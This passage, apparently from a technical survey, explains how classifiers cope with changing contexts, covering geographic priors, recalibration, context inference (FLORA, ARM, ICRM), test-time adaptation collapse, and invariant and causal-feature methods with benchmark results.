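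How an image classifier is combined with a location model can affect accuracy more than the location model itself. Zhu, Lange and Hamilton (2025), in *Investigating Different Geo Priors for Image Classification*, combined an image classifier for 55,300 species with a location model that covered only 44,800. The usual procedure gave the same fixed value to every species the location model did not cover. This value was higher than the location model's predictions, so it favoured the species that were not covered. Lowering this value to 0.02 raised accuracy by 2.4%, while changing the location model's size or training time raised it by only 0.1%.

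A more accurate range map may not be a better prior. In a release note quoted in the forum thread *CV suggestions have gotten much, much worse at San Jacinto Mountain*, iNaturalist said its new location model mapped species' ranges better than the old one but was not yet as good for identifying photographs. The old model had sharper boundaries, which iNaturalist considered useful for identification.

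Leaving out the division by overall frequency is especially harmful when a system judges each species separately, as bird-sound detectors do. Suppose a species has a probability of 0.8 given the sound, 0.6 given the place, and 0.3 on average over all places. Both clues make the species more likely than usual, yet multiplying their probabilities gives only 0.48. The full formula multiplies the odds from the two clues and divides by the overall odds, which gives 4 × 1.5 / 0.43 = 14, or a probability of 0.93.

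Sajja, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Discrimination*, compared the two on bird recordings from Australia and North America. Plain multiplication best separated recordings with a species from those without it, but made the probabilities less accurate. Dividing by each species' average frequency usually gave the best compromise.

### When the photograph already shows the place

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that, once we know the species, the image contains no further information about the place. Mac Aodha and colleagues admit that this isn't strictly true, because the background may show the location. If the image classifier has learned to use the background, multiplying by the geographic prior counts the same evidence twice.

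Suppose the two toad species are equally common in the training photographs, but nine out of ten toads at one site are spiny. A visitor there photographs a toad whose body features are 20 times as likely in a European toad as in a spiny one. The correct odds that it is spiny are 9/20 = 0.45, a probability of 31%. But if the classifier has used the dry hillside behind the toad as evidence, its output already includes the factor of nine. Multiplying by nine again gives odds of 4.05, a probability of 80%, and the toad is identified as the wrong species. Double counting does the most harm when a toad is unusual for the site, because a typical spiny toad would still be identified correctly, though with too much confidence.

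Double counting may partly explain the BirdSnap results. Mac Aodha and colleagues simulated locations by pairing each photograph with a separate sighting of the same species, so the background could not reveal the assigned place. The prior added 9.5 points with the simulated locations and 1.8 with the actual ones. However, 40% of the photographs had no recorded location, and many came from outside North America, so double counting is only one possible explanation.

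One remedy is to raise the geographic prior to a power w before multiplying. The prior counts fully when w is 1 and not at all when w is 0. A value of 0 would be right for the hillside photograph. *Adaptive Evidence Weighting for Audio-Spatiotemporal Fusion* (Ovanger, Harris and Keitt, 2026) tested this method on recordings of 264 bird species. Accuracy was 80.6% from sound alone, 80.8% with one weight for all recordings, and 82.6% when a small network set the weight for each recording.

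If the image and the place are strongly related even within a single species, Ovanger and colleagues recommend a model that takes both as inputs. This model can learn how much information the location adds to a particular picture, but it needs training images with recorded locations.

### Better probabilities and better ranking

With two classes, prior correction multiplies the odds of every patient in a context by the same number. This keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUC within that context cannot change. Accuracy may improve because some patients cross the classification threshold, and the probabilities become more useful for decisions such as whether a 20% risk justifies a biopsy.

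Adjustment can change the order of patients when one list includes several contexts. A patient with a probability of 0.30 at the clinic with 30% prevalence rises to 0.62, and now ranks above someone with 0.40 at a clinic where prevalence is still 10%. The order of candidate species for a single photograph can also change, because each species has its own multiplier, so a geographic prior can correct the top answer.

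Prior correction cannot fix every error in the probabilities. A more general recalibration is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Prior correction changes only the intercept a, by adding the logarithm of the multiplier. The slope b has to be below 1 when predictions are too extreme. Estimating both usually takes labelled cases from the new context, though Sajja and colleagues used average values of a and b from other bird recordings. On their Australian data, this reduced the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies from 0.550 to 0.315, while the AUC stayed at 0.927.

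Medical models can lose calibration while still ranking patients well. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. At a new site, its AUC was close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted, and its calibration slope was 0.304. With that slope, predicted odds of 9 to 1 should shrink to about 2 to 1, before any change in the intercept a.

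The average prediction can also be nearly right while individual predictions are not. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model* describes a model that predicts long stays in intensive care after heart bypass surgery. On an external group of 5,972 patients, the model predicted about 5% too many long stays overall, so correcting for prevalence would have changed little. Yet the calibration slope was 0.634, and the AUC fell from 0.774 to 0.645.

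When a model also ranks cases less accurately in the new context, recalibration recovers only part of the loss. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* describes a model that grades eye damage from diabetes. On photographs from a second collection, it detected 35.0% of the patients who needed referral, down from 92.7%, and its AUC fell from 0.984 to 0.795. Agreement with the correct grades, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.873 to 0.455. Recalibrating with labels from the second collection raised agreement to 0.583, recovering less than a third of the loss.

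A lower threshold could restore the detection rate, but it would cause many more wrong referrals. If the scores of each group follow bell curves of equal width, then with an AUC of 0.795, a threshold that detects 92.7% of these patients would wrongly refer about 61% of the others, compared with 6% on the original collection.

Local thresholds are most useful when the model still ranks patients well in the new setting. *Simultaneous hyperkinetic movement disorders phenotyping* describes how to set them when a model that recognises movement disorders from videos is applied to a group of children. The method uses data from a small set of local patients to choose how to combine the scores from ten-second stretches of video and where to put the threshold for each type of movement, without retraining the model. Such thresholds are uncertain when few patients have the disorder. With ten affected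 children, an observed detection rate of 90% has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

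## Inferring the context when it was not recorded

Many datasets lack the variable that a correction needs. A clinic may have recorded every temperature reading and diagnosis, but not which patients had just exercised. In the 1996 review of strategies, Turney described using clustering or time order to recover a missing context from the rest of the data.

### Clusters and time order

A clustering algorithm sorts cases into groups with similar features, without using their classes. Turney suggests clustering the training cases and adding each case's cluster number as a feature, because members of a cluster probably share a context. They probably also share a class, and Turney warns that this may explain some of the success of such methods.

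Clustering the thermometer readings does not separate the two groups that the classifier confuses. The readings form three clusters, around 36.6, 37.8 and 39.0 °C, and the middle one contains both the sick people who rested and the healthy people who exercised. If the clinic had also recorded everyone's pulse, clustering would probably separate the people who rested from those who exercised, but a flexible classifier could then use the pulse directly. A case's cluster number depends only on its own features, so it can help a model that is too simple to combine those features, but it gives a flexible model no new information.

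Events close together in time tend to share a context, so Turney suggests using the date, or the position in the file, as a feature. When the classifier is used later, the cases just before a new one are useful, but the date alone is not much use because it falls after all the training data. For example, if the last ten temperature readings at a clinic beside a running track averaged 38.4 °C, the next visitor has probably been running too.

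### FLORA

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, used time order in a family of algorithms called FLORA, which classify a stream of examples one by one and receive the correct answer after each prediction. One application was a program that moved work between computers. Its only inputs were the lengths of various queues, but the length that meant "overloaded" depended on the kind of work, which was not among the inputs.

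FLORA keeps a window of recent examples and a set of rules that fit them, such as "small and red". The second version, FLORA2, adjusts the size of the window after every example:

- If accuracy is below 70% and falling, or the rules have become long for the few examples they cover, it assumes that the context has changed and drops the oldest 20% of the window.
- If the rules are extremely stable, it drops the two oldest examples for each new one.
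- If they are fairly stable, it drops one.
- Otherwise it drops nothing, and the window grows.

Widmer and Kubat tested this on artificial blocks. The correct rule for classifying them changed every 40 examples, from "small and red" to "green or circular" to "medium or large". Accuracy fell sharply at each change and soon climbed back towards 100%.

FLORA3 also stores old rules and tries them again when it detects a possible change. When the three concepts appeared for the second and third times, it recovered faster than FLORA2 in almost every period. It did worse than FLORA2 when the third concept first appeared, because it sometimes brought back an old rule by mistake. A single mislabelled example could also make it drop a good rule. FLORA4 therefore keeps a rule as long as it predicts a class clearly better than the class's overall frequency would.

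FLORA detects a change from a rise in its prediction errors, so it needs the correct answers quickly. A program that balances computer loads gets them within moments, but a hospital may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis. The methods below need only unlabelled inputs from the new context, though someone usually has to know which inputs come from the same context.

### Summarising a batch of inputs

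Marginal transfer learning, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2011, gives the model both the input to classify and a summary of other inputs from the same context. The name comes from the marginal distribution, P(X), the distribution of the inputs without their classes.

For the thermometer, the summary could be the average of a batch of readings. With half the people sick, this average is about 37.2 °C for rested people and 38.4 °C for people who have exercised. A model trained on both kinds of batch can learn which threshold to use with each. Ten readings distinguish the two kinds about 99.8% of the time, which gives an accuracy of about 97.6%. Subtracting the average of ten readings, as in contextual normalisation, gave only about 95%, because every error in the average moved the threshold.

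A batch's average temperature can be a misleading guide to its context when class frequencies vary. A batch of rested people averages 37.68 °C if 90% of them are sick, and a batch of people who have exercised averages 37.92 °C if only 10% are. These averages are close, but the distributions have different shapes because the smaller group has lower temperatures than the larger one in the first batch and higher temperatures in the second. A summary that describes the shape can distinguish the batches. If everyone in the first batch were sick and everyone in the second healthy, the readings would have the same distribution and no summary could distinguish them.

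### Three ways to train such a model

A set encoder is a network that learns what to put in the summary. Müller and colleagues train one together with the classifier:

1. Pick a labelled training example and a set of other inputs from the same context.
2. Pass each of the other inputs through the encoder, which turns it into a list of numbers, and combine the lists, for instance by averaging them. The order of the inputs makes no difference.
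3. Give the example and the summary to a second network, which predicts the class.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the error, and repeat with other examples and contexts.

In use, the developer collects a set of unlabelled inputs from the new context, computes the summary and makes predictions. The networks' weights stay the same.

Adaptive risk minimisation (ARM, 2020) works in much the same way with images. One network turns each image in a batch into a context image. ARM averages these and attaches the average to every image in the batch as extra channels, much like extra colours. A second network then classifies the combined images. Each training batch comes from a single context, to match the conditions of use.

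An average can hide the one earlier input that matters. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023), in *Context is Environment*, therefore let the model read the earlier inputs individually. They call their method in-context risk minimisation, or ICRM:

1. Pick a training context at random and draw a sequence of examples from it.
2. Have a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots, predict the class of each example from its input and all the inputs before it. It does not receive the earlier classes.
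3. Adjust the network to reduce the total error over the sequence, and repeat with another context.

When the model is used, inputs from a new context arrive one at a time. It classifies the first without any context and the twenty-sixth using the 25 before it. Gupta and colleagues examined which earlier inputs influenced a prediction and found that they were often images with similar strokes or, when the model was classifying a train, other pictures of trains.

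They also proved that, with enough earlier inputs to identify a context from training, the model does as well as one that is given the context. A new context is harder, because unlabelled readings may form two clear groups without showing which group is sick. If each class follows a bell curve, then under their theory the model can still make the best possible predictions in a new context, provided that context is more similar to some training context than to any training context with its two classes swapped.

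### How much unlabelled context has helped

Gupta and colleagues tested on four sets of images, always in contexts absent from training. FEMNIST contains handwritten characters from many writers, and Rotated MNIST contains digits turned by various angles. Camelyon17 is the set of lymph-node patches from several hospitals that WILDS also uses. Tiny ImageNet-C contains photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The table gives average accuracy:

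| New contexts | Pooled model | ARM, no context | ARM, 25 inputs | ICRM, no context | ICRM, 25 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers (FEMNIST) | 79.3% | 49.5% | 83.9% | 78.7% | 87.2% |
| Angles (Rotated MNIST) | 94.2% | 36.5% | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% |
| Hospital (Camelyon17) | 68.6% | 61.2% | 59.5% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| Image damage (Tiny ImageNet-C) | 31.8% | 30.8% | 31.0% | 38.3% | 39.2% |

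The handwriting result is good evidence that context helps. ICRM starts slightly below the pooled model, but its average accuracy rises by 8.5 points with 25 unlabelled characters by the same writer. For the worst writer, accuracy rises from 59.8% to 69.3%. Another 75 characters add only 0.6 points to the average. In a control experiment, Gupta and colleagues trained the same model on sequences that mixed all the writers, and it reached only 81.1% with 25 characters, so it matters that each training sequence comes from one writer.

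Context cannot explain the more impressive-looking result on Camelyon17, where ICRM scores 92.0% with no context and slightly less with 25 images. Training on sequences that mix the hospitals works just as well, scoring 92.9% without context. The transformer itself is not the reason either, since the same network trained without sequences scored 50.1%, which is about chance. Gupta and colleagues think that comparing images during training teaches the network better features. They may be right, but there is only one test hospital, and accuracy on this dataset is known to vary a lot between training runs.

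More recent tests of ARM give mixed results. In *Chaos Is a LADDER*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared it with a pooled model on two WILDS datasets. On satellite images, ARM scored 47.9% and the pooled model 46.7%, but ARM did slightly worse in the worst region. On wildlife photographs, ARM scored 54.1% and the pooled model 42.3%. One likely reason for the difference is that the researchers computed a separate context for each wildlife camera but only one for the whole satellite test set, which mixes regions.

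The wildlife gain has its own weaknesses. The pooled model's accuracy varied by 5.5 points between runs, and every method did badly on rare species, with an average score below 15% when each species counts equally (macro F1).

Jiang and colleagues' own method, LADDER, trains a classifier for each training context. It compares unlabelled images from the new context with those from the training contexts, and gives more weight to the classifiers from the most similar contexts. D3G does much the same, but judges similarity from a recorded description instead of the images. On the satellite images, LADDER scored 50.2%, but giving all the classifiers equal weight scored 49.7%, so inferring the context added almost nothing. On the wildlife photographs, LADDER scored 61.7%, against 44.4% with equal weights. When every species counted equally, however, ARM scored 14.7% on the photographs and LADDER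 11.6%.

On some benchmarks, ARM does worse than the pooled model. *Guidance Not Obstruction* (2024) reports that ARM scores 64.8% on OfficeHome, against 66.5% for the pooled model, and 45.5% on TerraIncognita, against 46.1%. The OfficeHome result is unsurprising, since even knowing the true style did not help to recognise the objects. TerraIncognita consists of wildlife photographs, like the dataset on which ARM gained almost 12 points, but it has only four camera locations, whereas Jiang and colleagues trained on 64. Three or four contexts are very few for learning how the right prediction depends on a summary.

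*Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization* (Yan and Guo, 2025) uses the same idea, adjusting a trained model according to the average features of a batch, and reports the best results on standard benchmarks. The method also combines the predictions of several models, which often raises accuracy even without information about the context, so the batch average may account for only part of the improvement.

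Context can help much more when it includes outcomes. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) describes a model that predicts what an action will do in a simulated world. Its accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of rules rose from 31.6% with no examples to 69.3% with 256, without any change to its weights. Those examples showed the results of earlier actions, so they were closer to labelled data than to unlabelled inputs.

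### Adapting through the normalisation layers

Test-time adaptation does not need a model trained to read context. It starts with an ordinary network and changes a small part of it using unlabelled inputs from the new setting. The usual place to do this is in the normalisation layers, which turn the output h of each unit into

h′ = γ × (h − m) / s + β

In the most common kind, batch normalisation, m and s are the unit's average and standard deviation over a batch of training images. After training, the network normally uses stored values of m and s. The simplest form of adaptation instead calculates them from a batch of new images. This applies Turney's contextual normalisation inside the network.

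TENT, a widely used method from 2020, does this and also adjusts γ and β. With no labels to learn from, it tries to make the predictions more confident by reducing their entropy:

H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ, summed over all classes k

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of class k. A prediction of 60% sick and 40% healthy has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and one of 90% and 10% has 0.47 bits. The method relies on confident predictions being right more often than uncertain ones.

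The two steps can have different effects. Suppose the thermometer classifier was trained on rested people and is then used on a crowd of runners, half of them sick. It labels 98.9% of the runners sick, nearly all with high confidence. Recalculating the average moves the threshold from 37.2 to 38.4 °C and solves the problem. Reducing the entropy alone would only push the remaining 1.1% towards "sick".

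In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) measured the steps separately. They tested 75 conditions, applying 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity to small photographs from ten classes. Recalculating m and s raised average accuracy by 12.2 points, and TENT raised it by 13.3, so the first step accounted for most of the gain. With the most severe damage, TENT raised accuracy from 56.5% to 81.4%. Each method lowered accuracy in six or seven conditions, mostly those with mild changes in brightness, fog or contrast, where the original network was already at least 90% accurate.

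Gupta and colleagues' results for TENT are more extreme. Its accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 67.9% without context to 89.4% with 100 images, but its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C fell from 31.7% without context to 1.6% with 25 images and was only 2.1% with 100.

### Why test-time adaptation collapses

In a collapse, the network gives nearly every input the same class. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues, 2026) traces this to a skew in the predictions that exists before adaptation starts. The change of context moves some images of one class across the boundary into another, so the network already predicts the second class too often. TENT then makes those wrong predictions more confident and draws doubtful images nearby into the same class, so the skew grows with each step.

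They trained networks on one Camelyon17 hospital or on ordinary photographs and compared the share of images given one class before and after entropy minimisation:

| Change of context | Class | True share | Predicted before | Predicted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 2 to hospital 4 | Normal | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 2 to hospital 5 | Normal | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Clear photographs to dense fog | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

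A moderate skew corrected itself, but a large one came to dominate. These results also qualify the large gain on Camelyon17 that Gupta and colleagues found. Across all pairs of hospitals, TENT raised average accuracy only from 87.4% to 87.9%, because its accuracy fell to about 50% on a substantial fraction of the pairs.

The same thing happens in other kinds of network. *Uniformity First* (2025) reports that a network trained on images and text put about 20% of noisy photographs into a single class out of 1,000, and that reducing entropy made the imbalance worse. When the task is to outline an object, one class dominates from the start because most of the picture is usually background. *Balanced Prompt Adaptation against Entropy-Induced Collapse for Test-Time Binary Segmentation* (2026) describes how the network can then assign the whole picture to a single class.

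*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists three common conditions in which test-time adaptation fails: small batches, skewed classes and mixed contexts. Small and skewed batches distort the averages, as they do in ordinary contextual normalisation, and an average over mixed contexts does not fit any of them. Small batches probably contributed to the collapse on Tiny ImageNet-C, because a batch of 25 images can include at most 25 of its 200 classes.

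Some networks avoid part of this problem by calculating m and s within each image instead of across a batch. Nielen and colleagues tested TENT on two such networks, using severely damaged photographs:

| How the photographs arrive | ResNet (31.4% without adaptation) | Vision transformer (39.8% without adaptation) |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of damage at a time | 32.2% | 51.9% |
| Each batch mostly one class | 30.3% | 53.0% |
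| All 15 kinds of damage mixed | 32.1% | 33.1% |
| One photograph at a time | 30.8% | 51.7% |

With these layers, single photographs and skewed classes did little harm. But when the kinds of damage were mixed, the vision transformer lost almost 7 points instead of gaining 12. The way the network normalises is therefore only part of the cause.

Nielen and colleagues' remedy is to divide each image's entropy by the predicted frequency of its class, so that a class with 85% of the predictions counts no more than one with 15%. This raised average accuracy across the Camelyon17 pairs to 96.5% and prevented every collapse among them. The method assumes that the classes are roughly balanced, which suits Camelyon17, where half of the patches contain tumour. When each batch contained mostly one class, the standard version of the method gave the vision transformer 42.2% accuracy, below TENT's 53.0%.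 Averaging the predicted frequencies over more batches raised the method's accuracy to 56.2%.

### Recognising an unfamiliar context

A batch summary can also show that a new context is unlike any in the training data. Suppose the thermometer classifier was trained on readings from rested people and people who had exercised hard, and a clinic sends readings from people who have walked there, which raises their temperature by 0.6 degrees. Each reading alone looks ordinary, but 50 of them will average about 37.8 °C, more than six standard errors from the average for either training context.

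Müller and colleagues do this with the set encoder's summary. They measure its distance from the nearest summaries in the training data and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold using further batches from familiar contexts. If 95% of those batches fall below it, about one familiar batch in 20 will cause a false alarm.

They first tested this on handwritten digits with coloured backgrounds, where the task is to tell whether a digit is below five. They changed some labels so that the digit's shape gives the right answer only 75% of the time. The background colour gives the right answer 90% and 80% of the time in the two training contexts, but only 10% of the time in the new context, where the colours are reversed.

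| Model | Familiar contexts | New context |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, which relies heavily on colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model, which relies on shape | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching between them, based on a batch | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching between them, based on one image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching uses the ordinary model in familiar contexts and the invariant model after an alarm. Given a batch of images, it keeps nearly all the accuracy of the better model in each context. A single image is not enough to detect a change of context, because every combination of colour and shape also occurs in training. Colour and shape point to the same label in 65–70% of the training images but only 30% of the new ones, a difference that is obvious in a batch of a hundred.

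Müller and colleagues assumed a working invariant model was already available, but a developer would first have to train one. The alarm also shows only that a context is unfamiliar. If colour had given the right answer 99% of the time in the new context, switching to the invariant model could have lowered accuracy from about 99% to 73%.

The second test was to predict bicycle rentals from the weather, with winter as the new context. The batch summary separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00, while a score based on single inputs reached only 0.58. Yet the winter predictions remained poor, because the model had no way to learn how cold weather affects cyclists. The most useful response to detecting winter would be to withhold the predictions until some data on winter rentals is available.

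Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs can miss a change that does not affect the inputs. If a city halves the price of hiring a bicycle in June, the weather will look the same as in any other June, and the change will appear only in the rental counts.

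## Removing context information instead of using it

The corrections described so far all use information about the context. The opposite approach is to build an invariant model, which relies only on relations that hold in every training context.

### The case for invariance

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) argue for this in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, using photographs of cows and camels. Most pictures of cows show green pasture and most pictures of camels show desert, so a network can do well in training by relying on the background. It then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies with the country, while the animal's shape identifies it in both, but shuffling the pictures together hides this difference. A relation that has changed between two contexts may well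 change again in a third, so one that has held in all of them is safer to rely on.

They also give a numerical example in which an outcome Y equals X₁ plus noise with variance σ², and X₂ equals Y plus noise with variance 1. X₁ might be exposure to a virus, Y the severity of the illness and X₂ a symptom score. The variance σ² is 10 in one training context and 20 in the other. A regression of Y on both features gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 in the first context and 0.95 in the second. A regression on X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in both contexts, so it is the invariant rule.

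Invariance can reduce accuracy. When σ² is 10, the invariant rule has a mean squared error of 10, compared with only 0.9 for the pooled model. If a new clinic scores every patient's symptoms 10 points too high, the pooled model's error rises to about 89, while the invariant rule's stays at 10. If the scores are only 3 points too high, the pooled model is still slightly better.

### Two ways to remove context information

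Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation of the input such that the same final classifier is the best one in every training context. Checking this exactly would mean finding the best classifier for every context at each step of training. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead, and minimise

Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) at w = 1)²], summed over all training contexts e

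Here Φ is the model's output, Rₑ is its average loss in context e, and w is a multiplier fixed at 1. If raising or lowering w a little would reduce the loss in some context, the slope there is not zero and the penalty is positive. λ determines how much the penalty counts. The rule based on X₁ has no penalty, because 1 is the best multiplier in both contexts. Any rule based on X₂ alone has a positive penalty, because the best weight for X₂ is 0.95 in one context and 0.98 in the other.

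Colored MNIST, the coloured digits on which Müller and colleagues tested switching between models, was designed as a task where IRM should succeed. Shape is equally reliable in all three contexts, while the colours are reversed in one. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) held out each context in turn. IRM did better than a pooled model, averaging 70.2% against 58.5%, but only when the researchers chose the settings with labelled data from the test context. IRM's penalty also only approximates the exact condition. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reports failures of this practical version, most clearly on variants of the task where colour is the invariant clue and shape is not.

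Adversarial removal adds a second classifier, which tries to identify the context from the network's internal features. The best-known version is DANN, the method that failed to reduce the total loss on Cai and colleagues' satellite images. Training adjusts the context classifier to reduce its own error, and adjusts the rest of the network to minimise

classification error − λ × error of the context classifier

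Suppose each clinic's thermometer adds its own fixed error to every reading, and nurses take each patient's temperature in the mouth and on the wrist. Fever raises the mouth reading more than the wrist reading. The thermometer's error cancels in the difference between the two, so if half the patients are sick at every clinic, the difference contains no information about the clinic. A network whose features must not reveal the clinic can still use this difference, which will also work at a new clinic whose thermometer has a different error.

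Suppose that 90% of patients are sick at one clinic and 10% at another of the same size. Any feature that identifies the illness perfectly also identifies the clinic 90% of the time, so removing information about the clinic also removes information about the illness. A variant called C-DANN avoids this problem by comparing features only among patients of the same class.

### The record on benchmarks

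Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets, to compare such methods under equal conditions. They gave a pooled model and eight alternatives the same networks and the same number of attempts at tuning, and trained 45,900 networks in all. The table gives average accuracy in held-out contexts:

| Method | Tuned on data from the training contexts | Tuned by holding out a training context | Tuned on the test context |
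|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| Best of the six others | 67.2% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No method, however the researchers tuned it, beat the pooled model by more than one point. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, its average is 1.8 points below the pooled model's.

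The pooled model also beat the best earlier published results on four of the datasets, for example by 67.5% to 65.5% on OfficeHome. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect this was due to a larger network, careful tuning and random changes to the training images, such as cropping or altered colours. Those random changes also remove context information, because a network that has seen the same object in many colours cannot rely much on colour. So the pooled model on these datasets was already invariant to some of what changes between contexts.

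Results had changed little by 2025. Zhu and colleagues quote a 2025 paper by Teterwak and others in which a better-tuned pooled model beat all recent methods on DomainBed. On tabular data, Reddy and colleagues report average accuracy in new contexts of 77.0% for a pooled model built from decision trees, 73.3% for a pooled neural network and 64.9% for IRM. These are averages over random settings, which puts a method as sensitive to tuning as IRM at a disadvantage. Their 2026 conference slides, *When Shifts Happen*, still show IRM performing well below an ordinary neural network.

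In 2026, Li and colleagues reported that their method, which uses context features such as a picture's background, did better on standard benchmarks than methods that rely on invariance alone. They argue that the background can help whenever it contains information about the class that the object does not. For example, if a photograph shows only a distant brown shape, sand around it is evidence that the shape is a camel.

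### The defence of invariance

Supporters of invariance can reply that it has little chance to help on these benchmarks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the context changes how the pictures look but probably not which label is right. One rule can then be best in every context, and a pooled model can learn it. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, cite a similar argument by Salaudeen and others that many benchmarks favour the pooled model because the accidental clues it uses still predict the label in the new contexts.

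Tuning can also hide a benefit. When the test context is the one with reversed colours, a model that uses colour is right about 85% of the time on data from the other two contexts, compared with 75% for a model that uses shape, so tuning on those data selects settings that keep the colour. Holding out one of those two contexts for tuning is no better, because it leaves only one for training, and every relation is invariant in a single context. IRM scored 51.8% with one of these tuning methods and 36.3% with the other, both within about two points of the pooled model.

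Having too few training contexts is a problem even with perfect tuning. Arjovsky and colleagues show that, for a linear model, invariance imposes one equation per training context. With 100 features and three contexts, about 97 coefficients remain free, so many rules qualify as invariant, including some that would not be invariant in a fourth context. DomainBed's datasets have between three and six contexts each.

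These are good reasons to expect little from invariance on DomainBed, but they apply equally to a developer who has data from four hospitals. Some evidence from real data elsewhere suggests that invariance can help. *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015) describes predicting one gene's activity from the activity of other genes after an experimenter has altered one of those others. When the altered gene was not a cause of the target gene's activity, a model restricted to an invariant subset of genes made less severe mistakes than a pooled model. The researchers chose altered genes that correlated strongly with the target, so the result shows what a drastic change can do but not how often such changes occur.

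### Causal features against all features

In tabular data, researchers can test the idea more directly by choosing features that cause the outcome. If a model uses every direct cause, and the process that turns causes into outcomes stays the same, the relation between causes and outcomes holds however much the causes change. Under those assumptions, a causal model has the smallest possible worst-case error. But the worst case allows arbitrarily large changes, and another model may do better when the changes are mild.

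In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared feature sets on 16 tasks from health, employment, education and politics. They used published research to decide which features were causes. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes. They called obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes can also affect weight, and treated high blood pressure as an effect.

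On all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy in both old and new contexts, within the margin of error. They also lost no more accuracy than the causal models when the context changed, except on one task where the causal model always predicted the most common class. On eight tasks with enough training contexts, IRM and four similar methods did no better than ordinary models restricted to the arguably causal features. On all five tasks whose features included effects of the target, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new contexts.

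Some of this is unsurprising because the strict lists of causes were often very short. For two intensive-care tasks, the lists kept only 5 of 7,491 features, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal model did little more than predict the most common class. The longer lists of arguably causal features make a fairer comparison. On 15 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these lists was indistinguishable from the drop with all features, so leaving out the other features did not clearly make accuracy more stable.

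In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied that the test did not meet the theory's conditions. They examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models. Many features on the causal list, such as race and place of birth in the income data, were among those whose relations changed most between contexts, while the relations of many features not on the list hardly changed. Either the causal labels were wrong or there were hidden confounders. This is a fair defence of the theory, but a developer who picks causes from the literature will face the same difficulty.

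They also simulated a case that favours causal features, in which

y = a × x + s × (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a group of other features, b holds their weights, and s is 1 in training. The model with all features is more accurate if s stays at 1 in the new context, while the model with x alone is more accurate if s becomes −1. For values in between, if x and r are unrelated, the extra error from the r features is proportional to (1 − s)² for the full model and s² for the model without them. These are equal at s = 0.5, so dropping the r features reduces error only if their effect falls below half its original strength. Most people probably have a much smaller change in mind when they call a feature unstable.

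### Features that stand in for the context

Reddy and colleagues attribute the full models' success to hidden confounding. A feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can still stand in for an unrecorded variable that influences the outcome. In the thermometer example, a patient's pulse can stand in for unrecorded exercise. The pulse helps because it carries information about the context, which adversarial removal is meant to erase.

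They prove that adding such features makes the inputs more informative about the context and makes the relation between inputs and outcome depend less on it. In simulations with a known confounder, adding stand-ins also reduced the error. Their results on real tabular data are less decisive. Averaged over several of the tasks that Nastl and Hardt used, the decision-tree model's accuracy in new contexts was 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. Most of the gain came from features that may be causes. An ordinary neural network did slightly worse with all the features than with the arguably causal ones.

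Gupta and colleagues, whose experiments with unlabelled context came up earlier, go further and argue that adding context can itself reveal an invariant relation. In their example, the outcome is

y = α × x₁ + β × (context mean of x₂) + noise

For instance, a pupil's exam score y might depend on the hours the pupil studies, x₁, and on the class average of pupils' ability, x₂. The weights of these two factors, α and β, are the same in every class. But a pooled linear model given only each pupil's own x₁ and x₂ has to use the pupil's ability in place of the class average. If able pupils also study more, the model gives the wrong weight to study.

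Suppose α and β are both 1, average hours are the same in every class, ability varies as much between classes as within them, and the correlation between hours and ability within a class is 0.5. The pooled model then gives study hours a weight of 0.71 instead of 1, and its error in a new class grows with the spread of study hours in that class. A model that also receives the class average recovers both weights and avoids this error. Gupta and colleagues supplied the averages directly in this derivation, so it doesn't show how well a network can learn which summary it needs.

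Similarly, in the thermometer example, the rule "sick if more than 0.6 degrees above the healthy average for that activity" holds both at rest and after exercise, but applying it requires knowing the activity.

### Choosing features with unlabelled data

A stand-in helps only while its link to the missing variable lasts. Zuo and Wang's method, environment-adaptive covariate selection (EACS), decides for each new context which features to use:

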